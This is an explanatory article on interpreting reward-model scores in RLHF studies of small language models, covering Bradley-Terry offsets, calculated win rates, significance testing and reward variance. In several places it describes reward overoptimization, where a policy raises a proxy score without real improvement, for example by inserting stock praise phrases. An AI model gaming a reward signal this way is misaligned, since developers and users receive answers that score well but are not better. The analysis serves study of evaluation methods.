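# What reward-model scores can and cannot show about the gains from RLHF in small language models

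## What is a reward-model score, and how does RLHF use it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which answers are better. People cannot judge every answer the model produces during training, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements and gives each answer a single number, its score. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher scores. Many studies also report these scores after training as evidence that it worked. This is common in studies of small language models (here, models with up to about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable values in a network).

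*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to behaviour, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a good summary or a helpful reply. But people can say which of two replies they prefer, and they find this much easier than writing a good reply themselves. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, now places RLHF within a longer sequence of "post-training" steps, along with imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

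### The training pipeline

Classical RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A pretrained language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and SFT continues that training on example answers to the task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on Reddit posts paired with summaries the posters had written. The SFT model is the starting point for the later stages of RLHF and the usual baseline for judging their results.

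Annotators then give their preferences by picking the better of two answers to a prompt. Some of these answers come from the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. Even careful judges sometimes disagree. Their hired annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Engineers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a complete answer. After training on the comparisons, this model can score answers that no person has read.

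The last stage of RLHF trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and those of worse-than-expected answers less probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability before the update, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set limit, so that one batch doesn't change the policy too much. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, set the limit at a 20% change for models of 70 to 410 million parameters.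 The cycle then repeats, often many thousands of times. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the Reddit experiment with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and ran the cycle for a million answers.

### From comparisons to a score

No annotator ever supplies a score, only a choice between two answers. A statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the two. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. The model then sets the probability that a person prefers a to b at

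P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For an answer y_w that the annotator chose over y_l, the loss to minimize is

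L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over all comparisons. A one-point lead for the chosen answer costs 0.31, and a one-point lead for the rejected answer costs 1.31, so training pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the human choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Only differences enter the loss, and only differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose that every score is raised by an amount c(x) that may vary from prompt to prompt but is the same for all answers to one prompt. The difference becomes

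[r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b),

and both the predicted preferences and the loss stay exactly as they were. A reward model that scores two answers at 0.5 and −0.5 fits the data as well as one that scores them at 10.5 and 9.5. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call this a well-known under-specification, and count two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt.

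The score therefore has no true zero, and researchers choose different conventions for setting one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead set the untrained policy's average score to 0. A score of +1 is above the average reference summary under the first convention, but above the average answer before training under the second.

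Subtracting one constant from all scores also does not remove differences in level between prompts. In sample scores that Huang and colleagues report from a single 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, the human reference summary received −1.66 on a post about unwanted feelings for a friend and +1.34 on a post about a mother's loud television. The second summary may be better, or the two posts may only have different offsets. The training loss cannot distinguish these explanations because it never compares answers to different posts.

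Scores from different reward models can't be compared directly. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, using four random seeds for each size, and scored the same validation set with all of them. The mean score was 2.1 for the 1-billion-parameter models, 0.9 for the 2.8-billion models and 4.8 for the 6.9-billion models. The 2.8-billion models differed only in their seed, yet their mean scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If two projects use different reward models and one reports a mean reward of 3 and the other a mean of 1, those scores don't show which project's language model answers better.

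Scores can still be compared when one reward model scores the SFT model's and the trained policy's answers to the same prompts, because each prompt's offset c(x) cancels in the subtraction. Haque and colleagues therefore report the change in reward separately for each model and dataset pair, and use a shared reward model to compare across models.

The score's unit has a meaning, unlike its zero point, because doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities. A one-point lead corresponds to predicted odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring response is the preferred one. Those odds can be taken at face value only if the reward model's confidence matches how often it is right. Huang and colleagues found that their model's confidence did not fully match its accuracy, although it was more accurate when the lead was larger.

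### What the reinforcement learning maximizes

PPO does not pursue the score alone. The standard objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT),

where π is the policy, π_SFT the frozen SFT model, and E the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the SFT model's, and β sets the price of moving. For a single answer the quantity is r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)], so the policy pays for any answer that it now produces much more readily than the SFT model would. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for this penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the sort that the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores deserve most trust.

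The offset c(x) also has no effect on the policy that solves the objective exactly, which gives each answer a probability proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized to sum to 1. Two reward models whose scores differ by ten points can therefore have the same optimal policy.

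Papers use the word "reward" for several quantities that this objective brings into play, and three of them are easy to confuse:

- The reward logged in training is the average of r(x, y) over answers that the policy has just written to training prompts. It depends on the sampling settings and on local rules. Huang and colleagues, for instance, assigned a fixed score of −1 to any answer that never reached an end marker.
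- The reward net of the KL penalty is what PPO actually maximizes. With β at 0.05, the value in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a divergence of 50 costs 2.5 points, so a rise of 3 points in the raw score would leave a net gain of half a point.
- The score on held-out prompts is the average of r(x, y) on prompts that played no part in the reinforcement learning, normally without the penalty.

A curve labelled "reward" may show either of the first two scores, and its height is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which. The held-out score is better evidence because it tests whether what the policy learned carries over to new prompts. But it normally comes from the same reward model that was used to train the policy. If that model scores some feature of an answer too highly, it will do so on held-out prompts too.

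"Reward" has another meaning in direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed as a simpler method. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so no separate reward model scores the answers. The "reward" in its logs is β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]. This implicit reward is zero for every answer at the start of training and then measures how far the policy has shifted towards or away from an answer.

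### Proxy reward, gold reward and human judgement

Developers want to raise people's opinion of the answers, and the reward model's score is a substitute for that opinion. Researchers therefore call the score used to train the policy the proxy reward. They need a second measurement to check how well the proxy tracks people's opinion. Because human labels are expensive, they often use a second, usually larger reward model and call its score the gold reward.

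Gao and colleagues built the best-known version of this setup. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. This let them measure overoptimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the same arrangement with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a 3-billion-parameter proxy and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, and averages the gold scores over 500 held-out prompts.

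In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model is correct by definition because it produced the labels. Outside such an experiment, it is another reward model, with an arbitrary zero and its own errors. A rise in gold reward is stronger evidence of improvement than a rise in proxy reward because the policy was not trained directly against the gold model. But the two models may share a weakness, and a policy that exploits it will raise both scores.

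Human evaluation is usually a blind pairwise comparison. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt, in random order and without the models' names, and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Ratings give more detail. For example, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Other evaluations check correctness by comparing an answer with a known solution or a source text. Their results can contradict judges' preferences, because a judge may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

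Some win rates come from a language model's judgments instead of people's. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) used a frontier GPT model to compare policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with their starting points. A language model judge has an advantage over the proxy score because it is separate from the reward model, but its judgments are also predictions of what people would say.

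### Why small-model studies rely on the score

RLHF uses a reward model in place of human raters mainly because human ratings are expensive. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, calls them "costly, slow, and inconsistent", and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) presents the reward model as a way to avoid further paid annotation during training. Reward models are attractive for evaluation for the same reason. Gao and colleagues note that estimating preferences accurately takes many labels, especially when effects are small. By simple arithmetic, 200 pairwise choices give a win rate near 50% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, and reducing that to 3 points takes more than a thousand choices. Each additional checkpoint or setting needs its own set of labels.

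The computing for RLHF is now cheap enough for a student project. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), an academic study of RLHF, ran each of its experiments on two graphics processors. Training a reward model took one to six hours, and a PPO run took 12 to 18. Once the reward model is trained, scoring a few hundred more answers takes almost no time, while recruiting and instructing annotators could easily take longer than the whole experiment. Human evaluation is still possible at a modest scale. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) had people judge 200 test examples and reported reward-model scores alongside their judgments.

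Some small-model projects also do without human judgement at the earlier stage. Haque and colleagues made their preference pairs by damaging good text. They cut passages off halfway, shuffled the sentences, or swapped in text from another prompt. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to tell intact text from damaged text. Its score may help keep a 70-million-parameter model coherent, but the reward model was not trained on any annotator's preference between two intact answers.

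A study that relies on such scores uses the reward model both to train the language model and to judge whether training succeeded. PPO trains the language model to raise the score, so a higher score afterwards shows first of all that the optimization worked as intended. It remains unclear how much a higher score also shows about the quality of the answers, and whether to look for improvement in the average score, the spread of scores or the number of scores above some threshold.

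## What does a rise in mean reward show?

Suppose one reward model scores the SFT model's and the trained policy's answers to the same held-out prompts, and the policy's mean reward (its average score) is higher by more than chance would explain. The policy has then learned something that raises its score even on prompts outside its training, so the training worked by the reward model's standard.

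Reinforcement learning can fail to change a policy at all. Haque and colleagues describe a fault in common training software that silently freezes the parameters PPO is supposed to adjust, while the policy keeps generating answers and the program keeps computing losses. When they reproduced the fault with a 70-million-parameter model, mean reward did not change. A policy can also learn without the learning carrying over beyond training. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, found that policies could earn high training rewards and still do badly on the test set when they sampled answers differently in training and at test time.

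### When the score is itself the goal

In some experiments, a high score is all that the researchers want. In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) used PPO to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to respond to prompts in a positive tone. Their reward came from a sentiment classifier, a separate network trained on labelled film reviews to tell positive text from negative. On held-out prompts, the mean score rose from 0.27 to 0.80. Because the classifier measures how positive a text sounds, which is what the training was meant to increase, this rise is almost enough to show that the training succeeded.

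Ramamurthy and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and also had three annotators rate each of 100 continuations per model for sentiment and coherence. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Fluent text usually has low perplexity.

| GPT-2 version | Classifier score | Sentiment, rated by people | Coherence, rated by people | Perplexity |
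|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 | 3.10 | 3.60 | 32.2 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 3.58 | 3.46 | 33.8 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 4.36 | 3.16 | 41.9 |

Human ratings of sentiment changed in the same direction as the classifier's scores and ranked the policies in the same order. Coherence fell, however. With the KL penalty the drop was small enough to be chance, but without it the drop was clear (p = 0.001). The unpenalized policy had learned to insert phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. The annotators agreed with one another only weakly, so their exact ratings are less reliable than the order. Even so, the classifier score correctly showed the change in sentiment, but it did not show the drop in coherence because it measured only sentiment.

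The score from a reward model fitted to human preferences is harder to interpret in this way because it is only a proxy for what the developer wants. It also has no meaningful endpoints, unlike the sentiment score's 0 and 1, and this affects how researchers can report a gain.

### Points, not percentages

A percentage increase in mean reward is not meaningful, because percentages need a scale with a true zero, such as length or weight, and the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero of a reward score arbitrary. For example, a rise from 2.0 to 2.6 is a 30% increase. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the reward model's predictions, but the same rise is then from 12.0 to 12.6, or 5%. Subtracting 2 from the original scores makes the starting value zero, so the percentage is undefined.

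The sign of a score is also arbitrary. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model after pretraining, gives an open reward model's average scores for answers in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons. The answers people chose scored higher on average than those they rejected, but both averages were below zero.

Percentage changes in mean reward are arbitrary, and when the starting mean is negative, they also have the wrong sign. In one of Haque and colleagues' runs, the mean rose from −4.28 to −2.92. The usual formula, change divided by starting value, gives −32% for this gain. In another run, the mean rose from 1.69 to 2.41, about half as many points, and the same formula gives +43%.

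Multiples have the same problem. *slm-125m-ppo*, prajwal55's description of a 125-million-parameter model, reports that reward rose 3.6-fold during PPO. It also gives the increase as about 1.2 points, which would imply a starting score near 0.46. If every score were ten points higher, the same increase would be a rise of about 11%.

This model also shows that mean reward can rise without progress towards the aim of the training. The developer wanted it to decline questions that the supplied passage could not answer, but it declined none of 121 such held-out questions before or after PPO. The reward model did not cause this failure, since it gave refusals a median score of 9.6. But the policy wrote no refusals in 4,000 sampled attempts, and 99% of those attempts scored below 4.0. PPO can only make an answer more probable after the policy has sampled it, so the training favoured the better-scoring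 answers among those the policy already wrote.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in points between two answers to the same prompt can be converted into a predicted preference rate. If the answers differ by 0.6 points, the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one about 65% of the time. This conversion is valid for a single pair of answers but not for an average.

### A higher mean with fewer wins

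Suppose that a trained policy scores 4 points higher than the SFT model on 40% of prompts and 1 point lower on the other 60%. The mean gain is

0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−1) = +1.

Someone who puts this average into the Bradley–Terry formula gets σ(1), or 73%, and may conclude that people would prefer the new model nearly three times out of four. But the new model is ahead on only 40% of prompts. The correct procedure is to convert each difference into a probability and then average the probabilities:

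0.4 × σ(4) + 0.6 × σ(−1) = 0.4 × 0.982 + 0.6 × 0.269 ≈ 0.55.

The predicted win rate is therefore about 55%. The two calculations differ because σ flattens out. A 4-point lead already implies near-certain preference, so its last few points add little to the chance of winning, while every point counts in full towards the mean.

The reward model learned from data that recorded which answer people chose, but not how much better that answer was. A lead of 4 points means that nearly everyone would pick the same answer, but they might all do so for a trivial reason, such as a spelling mistake in the other one. A large gain in score therefore need not mean a much better answer, so the scores don't justify the extra weight that large gains get in the mean.

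A researcher who has the scores for each prompt can easily avoid the problem by reporting both the share of prompts on which the policy scores higher and the average predicted probability. Published studies often give only means and standard deviations, and some calculate a win rate from those.

### Fifteen PPO runs on very small models

Haque and colleagues' study is a good test of what mean reward can support because it applies the same recipe to five small models and reports losses as well as gains. The models were Pythia with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and SmolLM2 with 135 and 360 million. Each went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward modelling and PPO on three collections of text: TinyStories (simple children's stories), CNN/DailyMail (news articles) and Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text). Fine-tuning used 10,000 examples per collection. PPO ran for 250 steps of 32 answers,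 a total of 8,000, compared with the million that Huang and colleagues used. Each combination of model and collection had its own reward model, built from its own SFT model, and its own comparison on 200 held-out prompts.

| Model | Text | SFT perplexity | SFT mean reward | PPO mean reward | Change | Calculated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | TinyStories | 51.4 | 6.61 | 6.53 | −0.075 | 48.6% |
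| Pythia-70M | CNN/DailyMail | 70.3 | 6.22 | 6.04 | −0.187 | 45.7% |
| Pythia-70M | Wikitext-103 | 115.1 | 5.81 | 5.75 | −0.062 | 48.6% |
| Pythia-160M | TinyStories | 13.5 | −8.52 | −8.28 | +0.238 | 52.8% |
| Pythia-160M | CNN/DailyMail | 29.4 | −8.52 | −8.71 | −0.198 | 45.6% |
| Pythia-160M | Wikitext-103 | 53.5 | −8.40 | −8.35 | +0.044 | 50.5% |
| Pythia-410M | TinyStories | 6.5 | −4.28 | −2.92 | +1.355 | 59.9% |
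| Pythia-410M | CNN/DailyMail | 16.2 | 1.20 | 0.94 | −0.259 | 45.9% |
| Pythia-410M | Wikitext-103 | 25.4 | 1.14 | 0.10 | −1.043 | 39.9% |
| SmolLM2-135M | TinyStories | 7.0 | −0.92 | −0.69 | +0.226 | 53.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | CNN/DailyMail | 18.8 | 0.22 | 0.03 | −0.194 | 47.1% |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikitext-103 | 24.4 | −0.44 | −0.42 | +0.015 | 50.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | TinyStories | 5.3 | 1.69 | 2.41 | +0.724 | 59.7% |
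| SmolLM2-360M | CNN/DailyMail | 12.7 | 2.36 | 2.36 | −0.001 | 50.0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | Wikitext-103 | 16.7 | 2.71 | 2.98 | +0.272 | 56.5% |

Mean reward rose in seven runs and fell in eight. It rose for four of the five models on TinyStories and for none on CNN/DailyMail. Haque and colleagues report three statistically significant gains: Pythia-410M on TinyStories, and SmolLM2-360M on TinyStories and Wikitext-103. They report one significant loss, for Pythia-410M on Wikitext-103. Score levels from different reward models are not comparable. The 70-million-parameter model, for example, has the highest scores in the table but the worst perplexity.

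### A win rate without comparisons

No person or model compared any answers to produce the last column. Haque and colleagues calculated it as

Φ(Δ / √(σ²_PPO + σ²_SFT)),

where Δ is the change in mean reward, the two σ² terms are the variances of the scores across prompts, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. For Pythia-410M on TinyStories, Δ is 1.355 and the standard deviations are 4.14 for the SFT model and 3.48 for the policy. The square root of 4.14² + 3.48² is 5.41, and 1.355 divided by 5.41 is 0.25. A quarter of a standard deviation above the middle of a bell curve lies 59.9% of its area.

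The formula rescales the gain in mean reward by the spread of the scores, so a reward model with a wider scale no longer makes the gain look larger. SmolLM2-360M gained about half as many points on TinyStories as Pythia-410M, but its scores also varied about half as much, so the calculated win rates are almost equal. These win rates still only estimate how often the reward model gives the policy's answer the higher score, but a reader who takes "win rate" in its usual sense will assume that somebody judged pairs of answers.

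It is also only an estimate that assumes the differences in score follow a normal distribution. In the earlier example, with large gains on 40% of prompts and small losses on the rest, the differences have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.45. A normal distribution with those values would put the policy ahead on 66% of prompts, when the true figure is 40%. With 200 pairs of scores for every setting, counting the prompts on which the policy scored higher would have been easier and would have needed no assumption.

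The formula also treats the two scores in each comparison as independent. In effect, it compares the policy's answer to one prompt with the SFT model's answer to another prompt picked at random. Any offsets between prompts then no longer cancel, but stay in the denominator and pull the result towards 50%.

### How firm are the gains?

The same issue affects the significance tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out two ways to measure the uncertainty in a difference between models. The unpaired method treats the two sets of scores as if they came from unrelated questions, and its standard error is

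√(SE_A² + SE_B²).

The paired method takes the difference on each question first. Its standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. If both models tend to score high on the same questions, ρ is positive and the paired standard error is smaller. Miller recommends pairing wherever the models share their questions, and calls the reduction in variance "free".

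Haque and colleagues tested their models on the same prompts, but their published intervals match the unpaired formula. For Pythia-410M on TinyStories, dividing 5.41 by √200 gives a standard error of 0.38, and 1.355 ± 1.96 × 0.38 gives the published interval, 0.61 to 2.10. The same calculation reproduces the other two intervals for significant gains. If the scores correlate positively, these intervals are wider than they need to be, and the study's conclusions would be too cautious.

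Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, and fifteen independent tests would give at least one 54% of the time. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and found a false difference in at least one of the six pairs in 19% of trials. The paper also compared six real models of about 7 billion parameters, using fifteen tests. Five differences were significant at the 5% level, and three remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

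The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of Haque and colleagues' fifteen changes would need a p-value of 0.0033 or less. The two TinyStories gains meet this threshold, with p-values of about 0.0004 and 0.0005, and so does the decline for Pythia-410M on Wikitext-103. The SmolLM2-360M gain on Wikitext-103 does not, with a p-value of about 0.02. It also fails Holm's correction, a less strict procedure that *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies to every comparison, not just those a researcher chooses to report.

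A paired test, which requires the individual scores, could reverse that last verdict. With the published standard deviations, the Wikitext gain would be significant even after the Bonferroni correction if the correlation between the two models' scores were above roughly 0.4. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score alone, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. His data come mostly from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the figure may not transfer to reward scores. If it did, three of the small losses on CNN/DailyMail would also be significant at the ordinary 5% level, though not at the corrected one.

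Most of the other changes are too small for 200 prompts to detect. Under the unpaired method, a change had to exceed 0.2 to 0.75 points, depending on the setting, to count as significant. The gain of 0.238 for Pythia-160M on TinyStories would have needed to be about twice as large. Such results are compatible with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

### One training run per setting

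Haque and colleagues trained each setting once, so even with more prompts or a better test, their results could not show how much the outcome varies between training runs. Their intervals, as they point out, describe how much the result might change with other prompts. PPO involves random choices, including which answers the policy samples, so a different random seed can produce a different policy.

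Ramamurthy and colleagues trained with five seeds, so their results show roughly how large this effect is. The untrained GPT-2's classifier score had a standard deviation of 0.006 across seeds, which can only come from sampling its answers. For policies trained with a KL penalty, the standard deviation was between 0.012 and 0.022. Without the penalty it was 0.061, ten times that of the untrained model. Huang and colleagues also repeated PPO with different seeds, including four for their 1-billion-parameter model, and some runs produced overoptimized policies.

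The two TinyStories gains are therefore good evidence that these two trained policies outscore their SFT models on prompts of this kind. They are weaker evidence that running PPO again would raise the score of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Four of five models gained on the same text with the same recipe, which offers some support for that claim, but two of those four gains are within the range of chance.

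### The same runs by other measures

Haque and colleagues also measured the text itself, using ROUGE-1 and Distinct-1. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text, in this case the original continuation of the story or article. Distinct-1 is the number of different words a model writes divided by the total number of words, so repetition lowers it. The results for the four changes that they call significant were as follows.

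| Setting | Mean reward | ROUGE-1 | Distinct-1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, TinyStories | +1.355 | 0.351 → 0.323 | 0.119 → 0.110 | 6.5 → 7.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M, TinyStories | +0.724 | 0.355 → 0.335 | 0.135 → 0.156 | 5.3 → 5.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M, Wikitext-103 | +0.272 | 0.206 → 0.141 | 0.227 → 0.310 | 16.7 → 16.9 |
| Pythia-410M, Wikitext-103 | −1.043 | 0.219 → 0.216 | 0.165 → 0.144 | 25.4 → 27.5 |

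ROUGE-1 fell in all three runs where mean reward rose significantly. In SmolLM2-360M's Wikitext run, it fell by nearly a third, a meaningful proportion because a score of zero means that the texts share no words. It hardly changed in the run where reward fell by a full point.

This doesn't prove that the answers got worse. A story about a mother and her child can continue in many good ways, and most of them share few words with the original. The SFT model also has an advantage on ROUGE because it had learned to imitate texts from the same collection. In the Wikitext run the policy used a much more varied vocabulary, which alone could reduce the overlap. The new words might be apt or irrelevant, and neither ROUGE nor Distinct-1 can show which. Perplexity adds little, because the paper describes it in one place as based on the models' own continuations and in another as based on reference texts.

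The synthetic preference pairs are another reason to doubt what the scores mean here. A reward model trained on deliberately damaged text may well recognize an answer that stops mid-sentence or wanders off topic. Very small models often make these mistakes, so fixing them would be a real but limited improvement, and a higher score need not mean more than that.

Haque and colleagues print one pair of continuations from Pythia-410M on TinyStories, the setting with the largest gain (1.355). The SFT model's story gets stuck on who should do the laundry. In the policy's story, the boy washes the clothes, but the text includes the sentence "He did not know that he would be doing it quickly and carefully." The second story looks less repetitive. A single example can illustrate what the gain might consist of, but it can't show how common such improvements were.

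The comparison with other companies' models needs similar care. On TinyStories, the PPO-trained SmolLM2-360M had a mean reward of 2.41, against 1.35 for SmolLM2-360M-Instruct and 1.32 for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which their developers had trained to follow instructions on far more data. It also led on Wikitext-103, but the other two models scored as high or higher on CNN/DailyMail. The scores on each collection came from that collection's own reward model, which the other two models had never trained against. Even before reinforcement learning, the SFT model was ahead on TinyStories, at 1.69. Much of the TinyStories lead may therefore reflect the reward model's training on text from that collection.

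Haque and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They note that synthetic pairs may weaken the reward model and that annotators' choices could give a stronger signal for complex texts. They also say that 250 steps may be too few to show the full effect of PPO, and that the study covers only single replies, not longer exchanges. Most relevant here, they call for tests on practical tasks and studies of human preference, but carried out neither.

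### Does PPO need a fluent starting model?

Haque and colleagues generalize from the fifteen runs to what they call the capacity-headroom hypothesis. It holds that PPO helps a very small model, whatever its number of parameters, if the SFT model already writes fluently (with a perplexity below about 20) and the reward model clearly distinguishes better answers from worse ones. The proposed mechanism is plausible. Fluent text resembles the reward model's training data, so its scores are informative, but the reward model has no basis for scoring incoherent text, and PPO then learns from noise.

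The perplexity condition fits the results fairly well. All five gains above 0.2 points came from SFT models with a perplexity below 20, and the best change among the seven models above 20 was +0.044. But three of the eight models below 20 did not gain, and all three were trained on CNN/DailyMail, where no model gained. Four of the five gains came from TinyStories, which has the simplest language and gave each model its lowest perplexity, so the results don't separate the effect of a fluent model from the effect of easy text. The authors also chose the threshold of 20 after seeing these fifteen results. They present it as a rule of thumb for the models and texts they tested, and a fair test would need new models and texts.

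The condition on the reward model is harder to check, because the results list a perplexity for every setting but no measure of how well its reward model separates good answers from bad. Without that measure, anyone defending the hypothesis can blame the reward signal for any failure below the perplexity threshold, including the three on CNN/DailyMail.

A reward model can also spread its scores widely and still rank answers wrongly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compares several reward models on several starting policies. RM-Gemma-2B gave the most widely spread scores to every policy's answers and produced the largest increase in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, and the increase did not come with a higher score on the measure used as ground truth.

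## What does a narrower spread of rewards show?

Some small-model studies report that scores are higher on average and vary less after PPO, and they treat the smaller variation as a second sign of improvement. The usual measures of variation are the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean) and its square root, the standard deviation. However, "reward variance" has three meanings in this literature, and a low value can be good or bad depending on which one a study uses.

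### Three quantities called reward variance

- Pooled variance covers all the evaluated answers to all the prompts. It describes the width of the histogram when a study puts all its scores in one chart.
- Within-prompt variance covers different answers that one policy writes to the same prompt. It shows how strongly the reward model separates the answers that the policy is likely to give.
- Variance across reward models covers the scores that several reward models give to the same answer. It measures their disagreement, so it describes the reward models rather than the policy.

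Haque and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt, so they could report only the pooled variance of the scores. For Pythia-410M on TinyStories, the standard deviation fell from 4.14 before PPO to 3.48 afterwards. The policy's possible answers to each prompt may have become more alike, or its scores on different prompts may have moved closer together. With one score per prompt, we can't tell which happened.

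### What the pooled variance contains

The law of total variance splits the pooled variance into two parts:

Var(r) = E_x[Var(r | x)] + Var_x(E[r | x]).

Here E_x[Var(r | x)] is the within-prompt variance, averaged over prompts. Var_x(E[r | x]) is the between-prompt variance, which is the variance of the prompts' mean scores.

The between-prompt variance is partly arbitrary because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when an offset c(x) is added to every score for a prompt x. The offset doesn't affect the within-prompt variance, but it shifts the prompt's mean, so the between-prompt variance becomes Var_x(E[r | x] + c(x)). Some of this variance may reflect real differences in difficulty between prompts, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

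Offsets cancel when a study compares two policies' mean scores on the same prompts, but not when it compares the variances of their scores. Suppose training raises the mean score on one prompt from 1 to 2 and leaves the mean on a second prompt at 5. The between-prompt variance falls from 4 to 2.25. A reward model that scores every answer to the second prompt 8 points lower predicts exactly the same preferences, but that prompt's mean is now −3, so the same training raises the variance from 4 to 6.25. Whether the variance rises or falls therefore depends on the offsets.

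### A higher mean with less variety

A policy can look better on both mean reward and variance while losing its best answers. Suppose the SFT model writes two equally likely answers to each of two prompts. After training, every answer to prompt A scores 1.5 and every answer to prompt B scores 5.5.

| | Scores on A | Scores on B | Mean | Pooled variance | Within-prompt variance | Between-prompt variance |
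|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0, 2 | 4, 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| After training | 1.5, 1.5 | 5.5, 5.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The mean rises by half a point and the pooled variance falls by a fifth. The whole fall comes from the within-prompt variance, which drops to zero. The policy no longer gives its worst or best answers, and all its answers to a given prompt now score the same. Someone who tried prompt A twice and kept the better answer would often have got a 2 before, but can now get only 1.5.

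The trade may still be worthwhile for people who ask once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they would prefer the new answer to a randomly chosen old one about 60% of the time. The pooled variance doesn't help us judge this, and its 20% fall is arbitrary, because it would have fallen from 1 to 0 if the reward model had scored all answers to prompt B four points lower.

### The case for reading a narrow spread as reliability

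A narrower spread is an improvement when it comes from the model giving fewer bad answers. Most users see one answer at a time, and the harm from an absurd or offensive answer may outweigh the benefit of a slightly better average. If the scores on a prompt follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, about 2.3% of answers score below zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 3 in 100,000 do.

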